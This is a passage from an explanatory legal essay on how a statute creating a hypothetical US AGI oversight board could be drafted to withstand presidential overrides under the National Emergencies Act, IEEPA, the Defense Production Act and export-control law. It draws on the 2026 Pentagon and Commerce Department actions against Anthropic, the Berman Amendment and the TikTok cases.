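# Drafting an AGI oversight statute to withstand emergency override

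## What an AI oversight board is and how a declared national emergency works

An AGI oversight board is a hypothetical US government body with legal power to approve, condition or stop the development and deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. No such board exists as of December 2026. If Congress created one, its decisions would bind AI developers much as a nuclear regulator's decisions bind reactor operators. A president who disliked a decision might try to get around it using the many extra powers that American law gives presidents in emergencies. An emergency override is the use of emergency or national-security authority to set aside, bypass or disable the board's decisions. The drafters of the board's statute have to write it to withstand such an override.

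### What the board would do

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one such board. Hastings-Woodhouse supposes that the US government has brought the most advanced AI development into a single project under its control, and she proposes seven ways to make that project safer. One is a board with binding authority granted by an act of Congress. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model each time it wanted to move to a new level of computing power. It would also need approval to use a trained model internally for specified kinds of research. Both decisions come before any public release because some of the dangers that concern her can arise that early, such as theft of the model or its escape from its operators' control during training.

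The technical staff would have to bring the board a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe, at fixed checkpoints. These would come before training starts, after its main phase, before internal use, and whenever the staff want to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. The project could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority could decide smaller, reversible matters, such as a change to reporting rules.

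Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them, and she concludes that pauses are likely. The board she describes would therefore fairly often delay a project that the president may consider vital to national security. This matters to a drafter because those delays would give a president more reason to override the board than if it nearly always agreed.

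She wants the board's members to be civilians with technical expertise, and she models it on two nuclear bodies. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party. The Department of Energy must give it access and respond to its recommendations, but may decline them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has five members, and it makes binding policy on reactor safety. Her board's members would need the kind of expertise that the law requires of the first body's members, and its decisions would be binding, like those of the second. She would limit the board to technical safety, so it could order a halt but would have no say in how to negotiate with a rival country afterwards, though she concedes that the line between the two is blurry.

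Her plan also lets the president alone order an immediate halt to training, but the staff must satisfy the board before restarting it. The president and the board therefore conflict only when the president wants the project to continue. Congress could give a board the same say over private laboratories. In the government version, though, the president heads the organization that the board restrains, which probably makes the temptation to override the board stronger.

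### What Congress has considered

The bills before Congress in 2026 would create quite different bodies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, of their own bill, proposes to ban superintelligent AI outright and to pause other advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Their definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover AGI. Individuals who broke it would face up to 20 years in prison.

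The bill provides for a board of AI experts, but the board would only advise, and the agency would make the decisions. The president can normally remove the head of a cabinet-level agency, so a president who wanted a different decision could replace the agency head without declaring an emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September.

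U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy. Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. This is a good deal weaker than a licensing power, because a developer complies by taking part and supplying information, and the bill does not make passing the tests a condition of release. The bill also defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition does not cover training or internal use, the two things that Hastings-Woodhouse would put under her board. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend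 a permanent system of oversight, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A third bill, Senator Mike Rounds's *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), proposed an AGI steering committee inside the Pentagon. Senior defense officials would have studied where the technology was heading, written a strategy for adopting it and reported to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee's authority would have expired on December 31, 2027. The bill never got past referral to the Armed Services Committee, but Congress put a revised version into the annual defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) renames the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee and keeps both dates.

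Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the law gives this committee no staff or budget of its own. As of June 30, 2026, they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law does not require the Pentagon to announce this. Congress has enacted only one of these three designs, the one with no power to forbid anything.

### How a president declares a national emergency

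Presidents declared national emergencies for decades before any general law governed the practice. They did not have to identify the powers they were using, and an emergency could last indefinitely. In the early 1970s a Senate committee found that four outdated emergencies were still in force. One dated from the start of the Korean War in 1950, and the government was relying on it in Vietnam. The committee identified 470 emergency powers that Congress had given presidents over half a century, according to *National Emergencies*, a 2025 background paper from The Conference Board, a business research group. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976.

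Goitein (2024), in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, took the Senate through the act's procedure. She directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and is a critic of how the act has worked. The steps are these:

1. The president declares a national emergency.
2. The president publishes the declaration in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
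3. The president names the statutes whose powers he or she intends to use.
4. Every six months the president reports to Congress on emergency spending, and each house is supposed to meet to consider a vote on ending the emergency.
5. After a year the emergency lapses unless the president renews it.
6. The emergency ends sooner if the president terminates it or if Congress does so by a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature like a bill.

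The first step has almost no legal threshold. An early draft of the act required the president to find that a proclamation was essential to the defense of the Constitution or to the country's common defense, safety or well-being. The Senate committee in charge removed this requirement because it thought the wording was too broad, and left each emergency statute to define its own trigger. Most of those statutes do not define one, so for most purposes an emergency exists when the president declares it.

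Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), only the president can formally declare a national emergency, as Gioino explains. On the morning of December 2, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders would make such a declaration on the Senate floor. That day he told the chamber that "in my view AI is a national emergency". He lacked the president's power under the NEA, so the speech changed no law, and no vote followed it. Sanders wanted his declaration to lead to tighter control of AI. A president could declare an emergency for the opposite purpose, citing a foreign rival's progress and treating the oversight board as an obstacle.

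### What a declaration unlocks

The NEA gives the president no power to deal with the emergency. The Senate committee wrote that the act was "not intended to enlarge or add to Executive power". A declaration activates standby powers, which Congress has written into other statutes for use only once someone has declared or found an emergency.

*A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (Brennan Center, 2018, last updated in June 2024) is the source of the usual count of 150 emergency powers. Of these, 137 may become available when the president declares an emergency, and the other 13 only when Congress declares one. The full count therefore slightly overstates the number a president can make available by declaring an emergency, though Michigan Public (2025) still used it that way.

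The powers vary widely in scope. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* mentions redirecting funds, suspending laws and freezing foreign assets, while one provision in the Brennan Center's list lets the interior secretary close Fort McHenry, a historic site in Baltimore, for military use. When Goitein testified, presidents had never used nearly 70 percent of the powers. Most of the powers become available whether or not they relate to the emergency the president has declared.

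A declaration on its own suspends nothing. It gives the president only the temporary use of authorities that Congress has already approved (Wirkus, 2026, *Presidential emergency powers, explained*). To override one of the board's decisions lawfully, a president would need a specific power that covers it, either among the 137 or elsewhere. Congress wrote none of the 137 with an AI board in mind, but that helps the board only a little, because many of them are broad, and broad wording can cover cases Congress did not foresee.

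### How an emergency ends

The drafters of the 1976 act expected emergencies to be short, because each one would lapse after a year unless renewed and Congress could end it sooner. The yearly lapse has done little to shorten them because renewal has become routine. Goitein puts the average length of an emergency at close to a decade. The emergency President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran was still in force when she testified. In June 2025 The Conference Board counted 90 declarations since the act took effect and 52 emergencies still in force.

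The NEA originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) invalidated that mechanism. The case concerned a statute that let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to let a deportable immigrant stay, and the House had cancelled the decision in favor of Jagdish Chadha. The Court held that when Congress wants to change people's legal rights, both houses must pass the measure and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it. A concurrent resolution leaves out the president, so Congress amended the NEA to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

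If every member votes, 51 senators and 218 representatives could have ended an emergency under the original act. Now, if the president vetoes the resolution, Congress needs two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators can keep the emergency in force.

In 2019, Congress twice passed resolutions to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the southern border to move military construction money to a border wall. He vetoed both, and Congress failed to reach the two thirds needed to override either veto. In 2023, President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency, which he already planned to end the following month. The House had passed that resolution by 229 votes to 197, well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

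A clause in the board's own statute that let Congress cancel an emergency override by concurrent resolution would also fail under *Chadha*, for the same reason as the original NEA procedure. Congress can still provide that an emergency lapses unless both houses approve it, as several bills to reform the NEA would do.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then die, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his. The new majorities will decide which bills reach a vote, but a bill to create a board would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. The president looks unlikely to sign one for now. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, in September 2026, praised the administration's preference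 for working with AI companies over regulating them.

### Three forms of override

Suppose the board has refused to let a company begin a training run, and the president wants the run to go ahead.

The president could order the company to start despite the refusal, but would need a legal power to override it. Some standby powers already allow the president to suspend other safety rules. A 1969 provision in the Brennan Center's list allows the president, during a declared emergency, to suspend the rules on testing and disposing of chemical and biological weapons, including the ban on testing them on human subjects. If Congress put a similar provision in the board's statute, or if a court found one in another law, an emergency declaration could be enough to let the company start. Without such a power, the president would have to claim an inherent right to act in a crisis, a claim the Supreme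 Court rejected when President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War.

A president could also bypass the board by acting under a different statute, leaving the board's refusal formally in place. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industrial production for national defense and for most purposes requires no declared emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the executive might use it to make AI companies accept government contracts and to control who gets computing power, though she adds that lawyers dispute how far this could go in practice. An AI company would then have a refusal from the board and an order from the president, each authorized by an act of Congress, and someone would have to decide which act prevails.

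The third possibility is to disable the board by taking away its people, money or information, which requires no emergency powers. President Trump removed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a Biden-era body that examined major cyber incidents. After a series of large outages in late 2026, lawmakers were asking him to bring it back, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. An office can also be understaffed without anyone being dismissed. Oliverio (2026) reports, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The vacancies do not prove that anyone meant to weaken the office.

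The damage from an empty board depends on the default Congress has written into the statute. If every training run needs the board's approval, a board with no members blocks them all, which gives the president a reason to fill the seats. If runs may start unless the board objects, there is no one to stop them. Hastings-Woodhouse's design requires approval. It also gives the board the same access to data centers, information and personnel as the contractors on site. A president could try to cut back that access by classifying the work or refusing clearances to the members.

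## Which emergency and security powers could displace the board

The NEA's safeguards, such as the published declaration and the yearly lapse, cover only powers that depend on a national emergency. Several of the powers that could most harm an oversight board don't require one. The president or a cabinet secretary can use them after making a finding about national defense or, for export controls, by sending a company a letter.

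The powers below also differ in which board decisions they can override. Most mainly let a president block actions, and overriding a refusal takes a power to compel them. A president therefore has more ways to stop a model the board has approved than to force through one it has refused.

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, surveyed many of these powers for the Institute for Law & AI to find out how far the executive could regulate advanced AI without a new law. They concluded that existing powers would not add up to a full licensing system. A president would need much less authority to override a single board decision.

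### Powers that need a declared emergency

For AI, the broadest of these is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the act lets the president block, regulate or compel transactions in property in which a foreign country or one of its citizens has an interest.

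Such an order could bar a developer from dealing with a foreign customer or investor that the board had approved. It could also cut off a foreign testing organization whose evaluation the board had made a condition of release. According to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so an order might cover access to a model as well as payments for it.

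The president might not need a new declaration, because Executive Order 13873, which the essay mentions, already declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. That order would be a poor fit, though, because it targeted imports. IEEPA also has limits, including an exception for informational materials, and the Supreme Court has held that it does not authorize tariffs. A president would have particular trouble using IEEPA to order a training run inside the United States, since the order would have to concern some foreign interest, perhaps that of the company's overseas shareholders.

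Most of the other powers on the Brennan Center's list have little to do with AI, but the one on military construction might matter. In an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, the defense secretary may build projects that Congress has not authorized, if they support that use. President Trump invoked this power in his January 2025 proclamation on the southern border, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *Declaration of national emergency by President*. A president could try to use it to build a data center on a military base and have the Pentagon train the model there. If the board's statute covered only private companies, the board would have no authority over that training run.

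### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the likeliest way around a refusal, because the government can use it to order companies to produce things. Its present form is narrower than the one Congress passed in 1950. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let four of its seven titles expire in 1953, among them the power to requisition property. A president therefore can't use it to seize a laboratory. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, describes the three titles that remain:

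- Title I lets the president require companies to put certain contracts ahead of all others. It also covers the allocation of scarce resources.
- Title III provides loans, subsidies and other help to expand production.
- Title VII lets the government collect information from industry, protect some agreements between companies from antitrust law, and block foreign takeovers.

The trigger is "national defense", a term Congress has widened over the years to include energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. In practice the president decides what qualifies. On June 11, 2026, President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. In October he determined that shortfalls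 in energy production were a risk to national defense, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026).

Suppose the board has refused a training run and the Pentagon then places a priority order for a model more capable than any the company has built. The company can't fill the order without the run. It may be able to reject the order, because Commerce Department rules let a company turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. But the department can rewrite those rules.

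The company may also prefer to obey a DPA order because section 707 of the act protects anyone who complies from damages and penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the board fined the company for training without approval, the company would argue that section 707 bars the fine. A drafter who overlooked that section could write a prohibition with no enforceable penalty.

Lawyers disagree about how far the DPA applies to AI. The dispute began with President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Mehra argues that Biden went beyond the act, whose traditional purpose was to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis. Bullock and colleagues find some of the public objections to the order legally dubious, including the claim that the act concerns production and gives no power to restrict. That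 claim would do little to help an oversight board, because an order to train and deliver a model is an order to produce, which is closer to the act's original purpose than Biden's reporting rules were. Mehra's point about tangible goods would help the board more, as would the doubt about whether the government can demand a product that does not exist yet.

As of early December 2026, the DPA is in force but due to expire on December 11. The clause that extended it from September 30 appears in the Congressional Record (2026) and was part of a spending law that the president signed on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In June, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama had proposed an extension to September 2031 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026).

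If Congress misses the December date, agencies will lose the power to issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone thinks they could arguably still place orders under existing ones. The act lapsed for most of a year from October 1990 and again in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it both times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, four provisions never expire, including the protection in section 707. A drafter should therefore assume that the act will be available.

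### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to open its technology to unrestricted military use or lose its contract. The Associated Press, citing a person familiar with the meeting, reported that officials also warned they could use the DPA to get more authority over the company's products without its agreement, or designate it a supply chain risk. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) confirmed both threats through its own sources.

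Anthropic objected to the use of its models for final targeting decisions without human intervention and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In a February 26 statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW, Amodei said that as far as the company knew, these exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and in June Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court.

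The Pentagon's supply-chain powers let it exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems, even without a declared emergency, if it finds that an adversary could sabotage or subvert the product. Exclusion could punish a company for obeying the board, though it would not reverse the board's decisions. If the board approved a model on condition that nobody used it to select targets without human review, the Pentagon could treat that condition as a reason to exclude the company. The company would then have a strong motive to ask the board to remove the condition. In the Anthropic dispute, the company had set the restrictions itself. Restrictions set by a board would give a company a legal reason to refuse, though they would not save its contract.

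### Export controls and the June 2026 order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs a license for a named item or activity. The letter takes effect at once, and the government does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issued a public rule.

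At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest and most powerful models. The letter required a license before any foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to either model. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

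The two sides disagree about what led to the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety restrictions. He said the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyberweapon, and that the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

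The letter cited two legal grounds, neither of which involves the NEA. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies them as section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, the part of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military-intelligence services.

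On June 26 a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos, but left the requirement for Fable unchanged. The same day another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would give its new models first to a small group of partners. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Commerce Department partly reversed the restriction on Anthropic after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations, which would put the reversal around the end of June.

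Several lawyers doubted that the department had the authority it claimed. The most basic objection is that using a model over the internet is not an export. A foreigner who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release", and the bureau said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also treat remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the rules to such use. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked the power. The bill is some evidence of that, but Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

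The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model differs from access to ordinary software because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat handing over that version as a release of the source code. It is hard to see why copying a model through its answers should be treated differently.

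A separate problem is that the military-intelligence rule applies to certain countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the rule that way, though the firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and he thinks some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could meet that definition. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it would justify control over dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. The ban would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which was the fact in dispute.

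An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. By then both models had been offline for eleven days, so the government had already got what it wanted from the letter, even if the objections are right.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but he said "is-informed" letters do not necessarily follow the same process. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

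Even if an oversight board had approved Fable's release a week earlier, export law would not have required the Commerce Department to consult it, and the department's letter would still have taken the model offline. The letter could also have made the board's conditions impossible to meet. If the board had told Anthropic to repair the jailbreak within ten days, for example, the company would have had to do so while its foreign employees were barred from the model. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed for the repair.

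An export letter can't authorize a training run that the board has refused, because a license only lifts the export restriction, but the bureau can still use one to pressure a company. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the president's June executive order, which set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. That process could become a second approval system alongside the board's, which the president controls and companies join because they fear a letter.

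### Section 706 and the reach of the NEA

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is harder to classify, because it has several triggers. Once the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a state of public peril or disaster, or "other national emergency", the government can close or take control of radio stations and certain electronic devices. Bullock and colleagues think these devices might include computers and servers, though they consider the power unlikely to be used for AI. That reading is a stretch for a law about radio, but it would let a president close a data center where the board had allowed training, or put a federal agency in control of one to carry out a run the board had refused.

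Whether the NEA's limits would apply depends on which trigger the president chose. The closest guidance is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Emergency Statutes That Do Not Expressly Require a National Emergency Declaration* (2016), a Justice Department opinion for the White House counsel. It addresses laws that grant a power "in time of national emergency" without requiring anyone to declare one. The office had said in 1978 that the NEA applied to one of these laws, but contradicted itself in 1982 by saying that the NEA covered only laws that expressly require a declaration.

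The 2016 opinion adopted the wider reading. The NEA covers "any provisions of law" that confer powers for use during a national emergency, with no exception for laws that don't mention a declaration. The office added that the narrower reading would make the NEA's requirement nearly pointless, since it would apply only to laws that already required a declaration. A president who wants to use any such law must therefore declare an emergency and accept the NEA's limits, unless Congress has exempted that law.

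The office expressly left open whether the NEA applies to laws with other triggers. A president who used section 706 after proclaiming a "threat of war" could argue that no national emergency was involved and that the power did not lapse after a year.

The DPA's main powers are outside the NEA because they do not depend on a national emergency. While Congress was considering the NEA, Antonin Scalia, who led the office in 1975 and later joined the Supreme Court, told a House subcommittee that the part of the bill ending old emergencies would not affect the DPA. He said people might call the DPA an emergency statute, but nobody had to declare an emergency to use it.

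### Two drafting mistakes

The statute has to protect the Board from powers that need no declaration of national emergency, because the government turned to such powers in both of its 2026 disputes with Anthropic. A drafter might write, "The President may not use any power made available by a declaration of national emergency to alter a decision of the Board." That clause would cover IEEPA and the military construction power, but it would not have covered the DPA threat of February 2026 or the export letter of June. A president could also try to avoid it under section 706 by citing a threat of war.

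The other mistake is to write, "The National Emergencies Act shall not apply to this Act." The NEA only limits powers that come from other laws, so exempting the statute from it takes no power away from the president. This mistake is easier to make because the words look protective.

The NEA's own list of exempted laws shows how such a clause works. Each law on the list grants the executive some power, and the exemption preserved that power while freeing it from the NEA's procedure. The original list included section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which presidents had used to control foreign financial dealings in peacetime. The NEA ended most of the powers that presidents still held under old emergencies, but not those under section 5(b). Congress had to restrict that section separately in 1977, when it limited new uses to wartime and passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies.

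A clause exempting an AI statute from the NEA probably does nothing if the statute gives the president no emergency power of its own. It does harm if another section lets the president suspend a board order "during a national emergency". On the 2016 reading, the NEA's procedure and its yearly lapse would apply to that power automatically, but the exemption would remove both. The president could then claim that an emergency existed, suspend the order and leave it suspended indefinitely.

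A broader version of the clause would do more damage. If it said that the NEA "shall not apply to any action affecting the Board", the president would still have to declare an emergency before using IEEPA, because IEEPA itself requires one. But the yearly lapse and Congress's fast route to a vote on ending the emergency both come from the NEA, so a president could argue that neither applied to an order against the board.

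Careful drafting makes this mistake worse. Under the NEA's express-reference rule, a later law overrides the Act's provisions on declaring and ending emergencies only if it refers to them and specifically says that it overrides them. A precise exemption would therefore remove the limits, while a vague one might fail and leave them in place. A court might save the clause by reading it according to its evident purpose, but the president's order would be in force while the board waited for that ruling.

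## The view that the law should name the powers that may not touch the board

An exclusion clause names powers that nobody may use against a protected body or activity. For the board, it might read: "Neither the President nor any other official may use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Defense Production Act or the Export Control Reform Act to alter, suspend or defeat a decision of the Board." This wording covers powers whether or not they require a declared emergency.

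The main argument for listing the powers that may not be used against the board is that it simplifies lawsuits over emergency orders. Without a list, whoever challenges an order may have to argue that the danger is exaggerated or that the order is a poor response to it, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a president on either point. If the statute lists the powers, the judge has to decide whether the order relied on one of them and whether it altered a decision of the board, and can rule against the order even while accepting everything the president says about the danger.

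The clause should also help when nobody sues. Government lawyers usually review an order before anyone signs it, and a lawyer who can point to a sentence in a statute is better placed to object than one who has to argue from the statute's general purpose.

### IEEPA's exception for informational materials

The best American test of the idea is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the sanctions law. Since Congress passed it in 1977, it has barred the president from regulating personal communications, such as letters and telephone calls. Congress extended the protection to books, films and news in 1988.

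Judge Susan Graber (2003), in *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc*, traced the change to two government practices. Officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries. The Treasury had also nominally allowed Americans to import Cuban publications, but made it nearly impossible by requiring importers to pay into blocked American bank accounts that the Cuban sellers could not use. Courts had generally tolerated such practices, reasoning that the sanctions were aimed at trade and any harm to the flow of information was incidental.

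Congress responded with the Berman Amendment, which took away the president's authority "to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of publications, films, photographs and "other informational materials". The word "indirectly" covered the blocked accounts, so the president could no longer use a rule about bank payments to effectively ban books.

The Treasury then read the amendment narrowly. Its 1989 regulations left out telecommunications transmissions and anything "not fully created and in existence" when the parties made their deal. Both limits applied when the television network ABC agreed to pay $8.7 million for exclusive live coverage of the 1991 Pan American Games in Havana. About three quarters of the money would go to the Cuban organizers. The Treasury refused a license on those terms but offered one if the payments went into a blocked account, the same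 arrangement that had prompted Congress to pass the amendment.

ABC lost in *Capital Cities/ABC, Inc. v. Brady* (1990). Judge John Sprizzo found that "other informational materials" could reasonably be read to cover only physical items or to include broadcasts as well. Because the phrase was ambiguous, he deferred to the Treasury. He added that too wide a reading might intrude on the president's constitutional authority over foreign affairs.

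In 1994 Congress widened the exclusion to cover information "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and added artworks, compact disks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds to the list. The conferees complained in their report that the Treasury had interpreted the 1988 language restrictively, but explained that the amendment addressed only some of those interpretations. It did not address the rule about works not yet created. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld that rule in the case of a man who had sold customized software to Iran. The court reasoned that Congress had known of the Treasury's position and left it alone, so the 1994 amendment ended up strengthening the rule it did not correct.

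The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, also shows the danger of a waiver. Another paragraph of the same subsection protects donations of food, clothing and medicine unless the president determines that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency, and presidents now routinely make that determination in sanctions orders. The paragraph on informational materials has no such waiver, which is probably a major reason it has survived.

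Some evidence suggests that officials follow the exclusion without a court order. The Treasury's rules on American investment in certain foreign technologies, including AI, repeat it in a separate section, *IEEPA statutory exception* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). When President Trump imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the customs agency published a list of exempt goods, reproduced in *Trump Tariff Exemption* by the law firm Great Lakes Customs Law. The list includes vinyl records and pre-recorded discs, but also some flags and decorative lamps, so the agency does not seem to have read the exclusion narrowly. But exempting a few goods from a tariff costs a government very little. The Treasury read the exclusion much more narrowly when deciding whether millions of dollars could go to Cuba.

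### The TikTok cases

On August 6, 2020, President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, relying on an emergency over information technology that he had declared the year before. On September 18, the Commerce Department listed five kinds of business dealings it would prohibit. It would bar app stores from distributing or updating TikTok after September 27. From November 12, it would also bar American companies from hosting the app, delivering its content, carrying its traffic under direct contracts or using its code in other software. Together, these prohibitions would have shut TikTok down for its more than 100 million American users.

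TikTok sued on the day Commerce published the list, and on September 23 it asked for an emergency ruling. Judge Carl Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, heard argument on September 27 and blocked the app-store ban that day, hours before it was due to start. He put off ruling on the November prohibitions because they were not yet imminent.

Three people who made videos on TikTok for a living brought a separate case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. On September 26 Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them a temporary order against the app-store ban, finding that they had not shown it would do them irreparable harm. They filed a new motion on October 13, aimed at the November prohibitions, and on October 30 she blocked the entire list nationwide. Commerce announced on November 17 that it was complying with her order.

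Nichols, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, blocked the remaining prohibitions on December 7 in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020). The government had already appealed Beetlestone's order, and he did not want to leave TikTok unprotected if it were overturned. He also faulted Commerce for never considering whether to wait and see if a sale would solve the problem, even though the president had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The ban would have taken effect even if the sale had gone through.

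The government's central argument in both cases was that it was regulating dealings between businesses and had left users free to exchange whatever they liked. Both judges answered that this was at least indirect regulation of what users exchanged, since the prohibitions would leave them with no working app. The government also tried several other arguments:

- It argued that courts could not review the ban at all, because Congress had kept the oversight of emergencies for itself and had left the choice of measures to the executive. Beetlestone replied that the exclusion gave her a legal standard to apply, which is what a court needs in order to review an official's discretion.
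- It invoked the Treasury's rule on works not yet created, since people make most TikTok videos after joining the app. Nichols noted that users often film elsewhere and post later. Beetlestone thought the rule concerned items made to order for one buyer, whereas TikTok videos go out to a mass audience.
- It warned that a broad reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" that a hostile government could exploit. Nichols conceded that "there is something to this argument" but found no support for it in the text. Beetlestone answered that Congress had created just such a zone on purpose.

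These rulings support the main claim for exclusion clauses. Nichols accepted that the government had "ample evidence" of a serious threat from China, but he did not have to weigh that threat against the statute, because Congress had already excluded informational materials from the power. President Trump appointed Nichols and President Obama appointed Beetlestone, which makes it harder to attribute the result to politics.

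However, the rulings were only preliminary. Each judge had to decide whether the challengers were likely to win, and the standard Beetlestone applied did not require even a better-than-even chance. The facts also favored the challengers. TikTok exists mainly to carry material that the exclusion protects, so neither judge had to decide how far the protection extends.

### How the words "directly or indirectly" work

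The two judges agreed on the result but disagreed about what counts as indirect regulation, and the difference would matter a good deal to an AI board.

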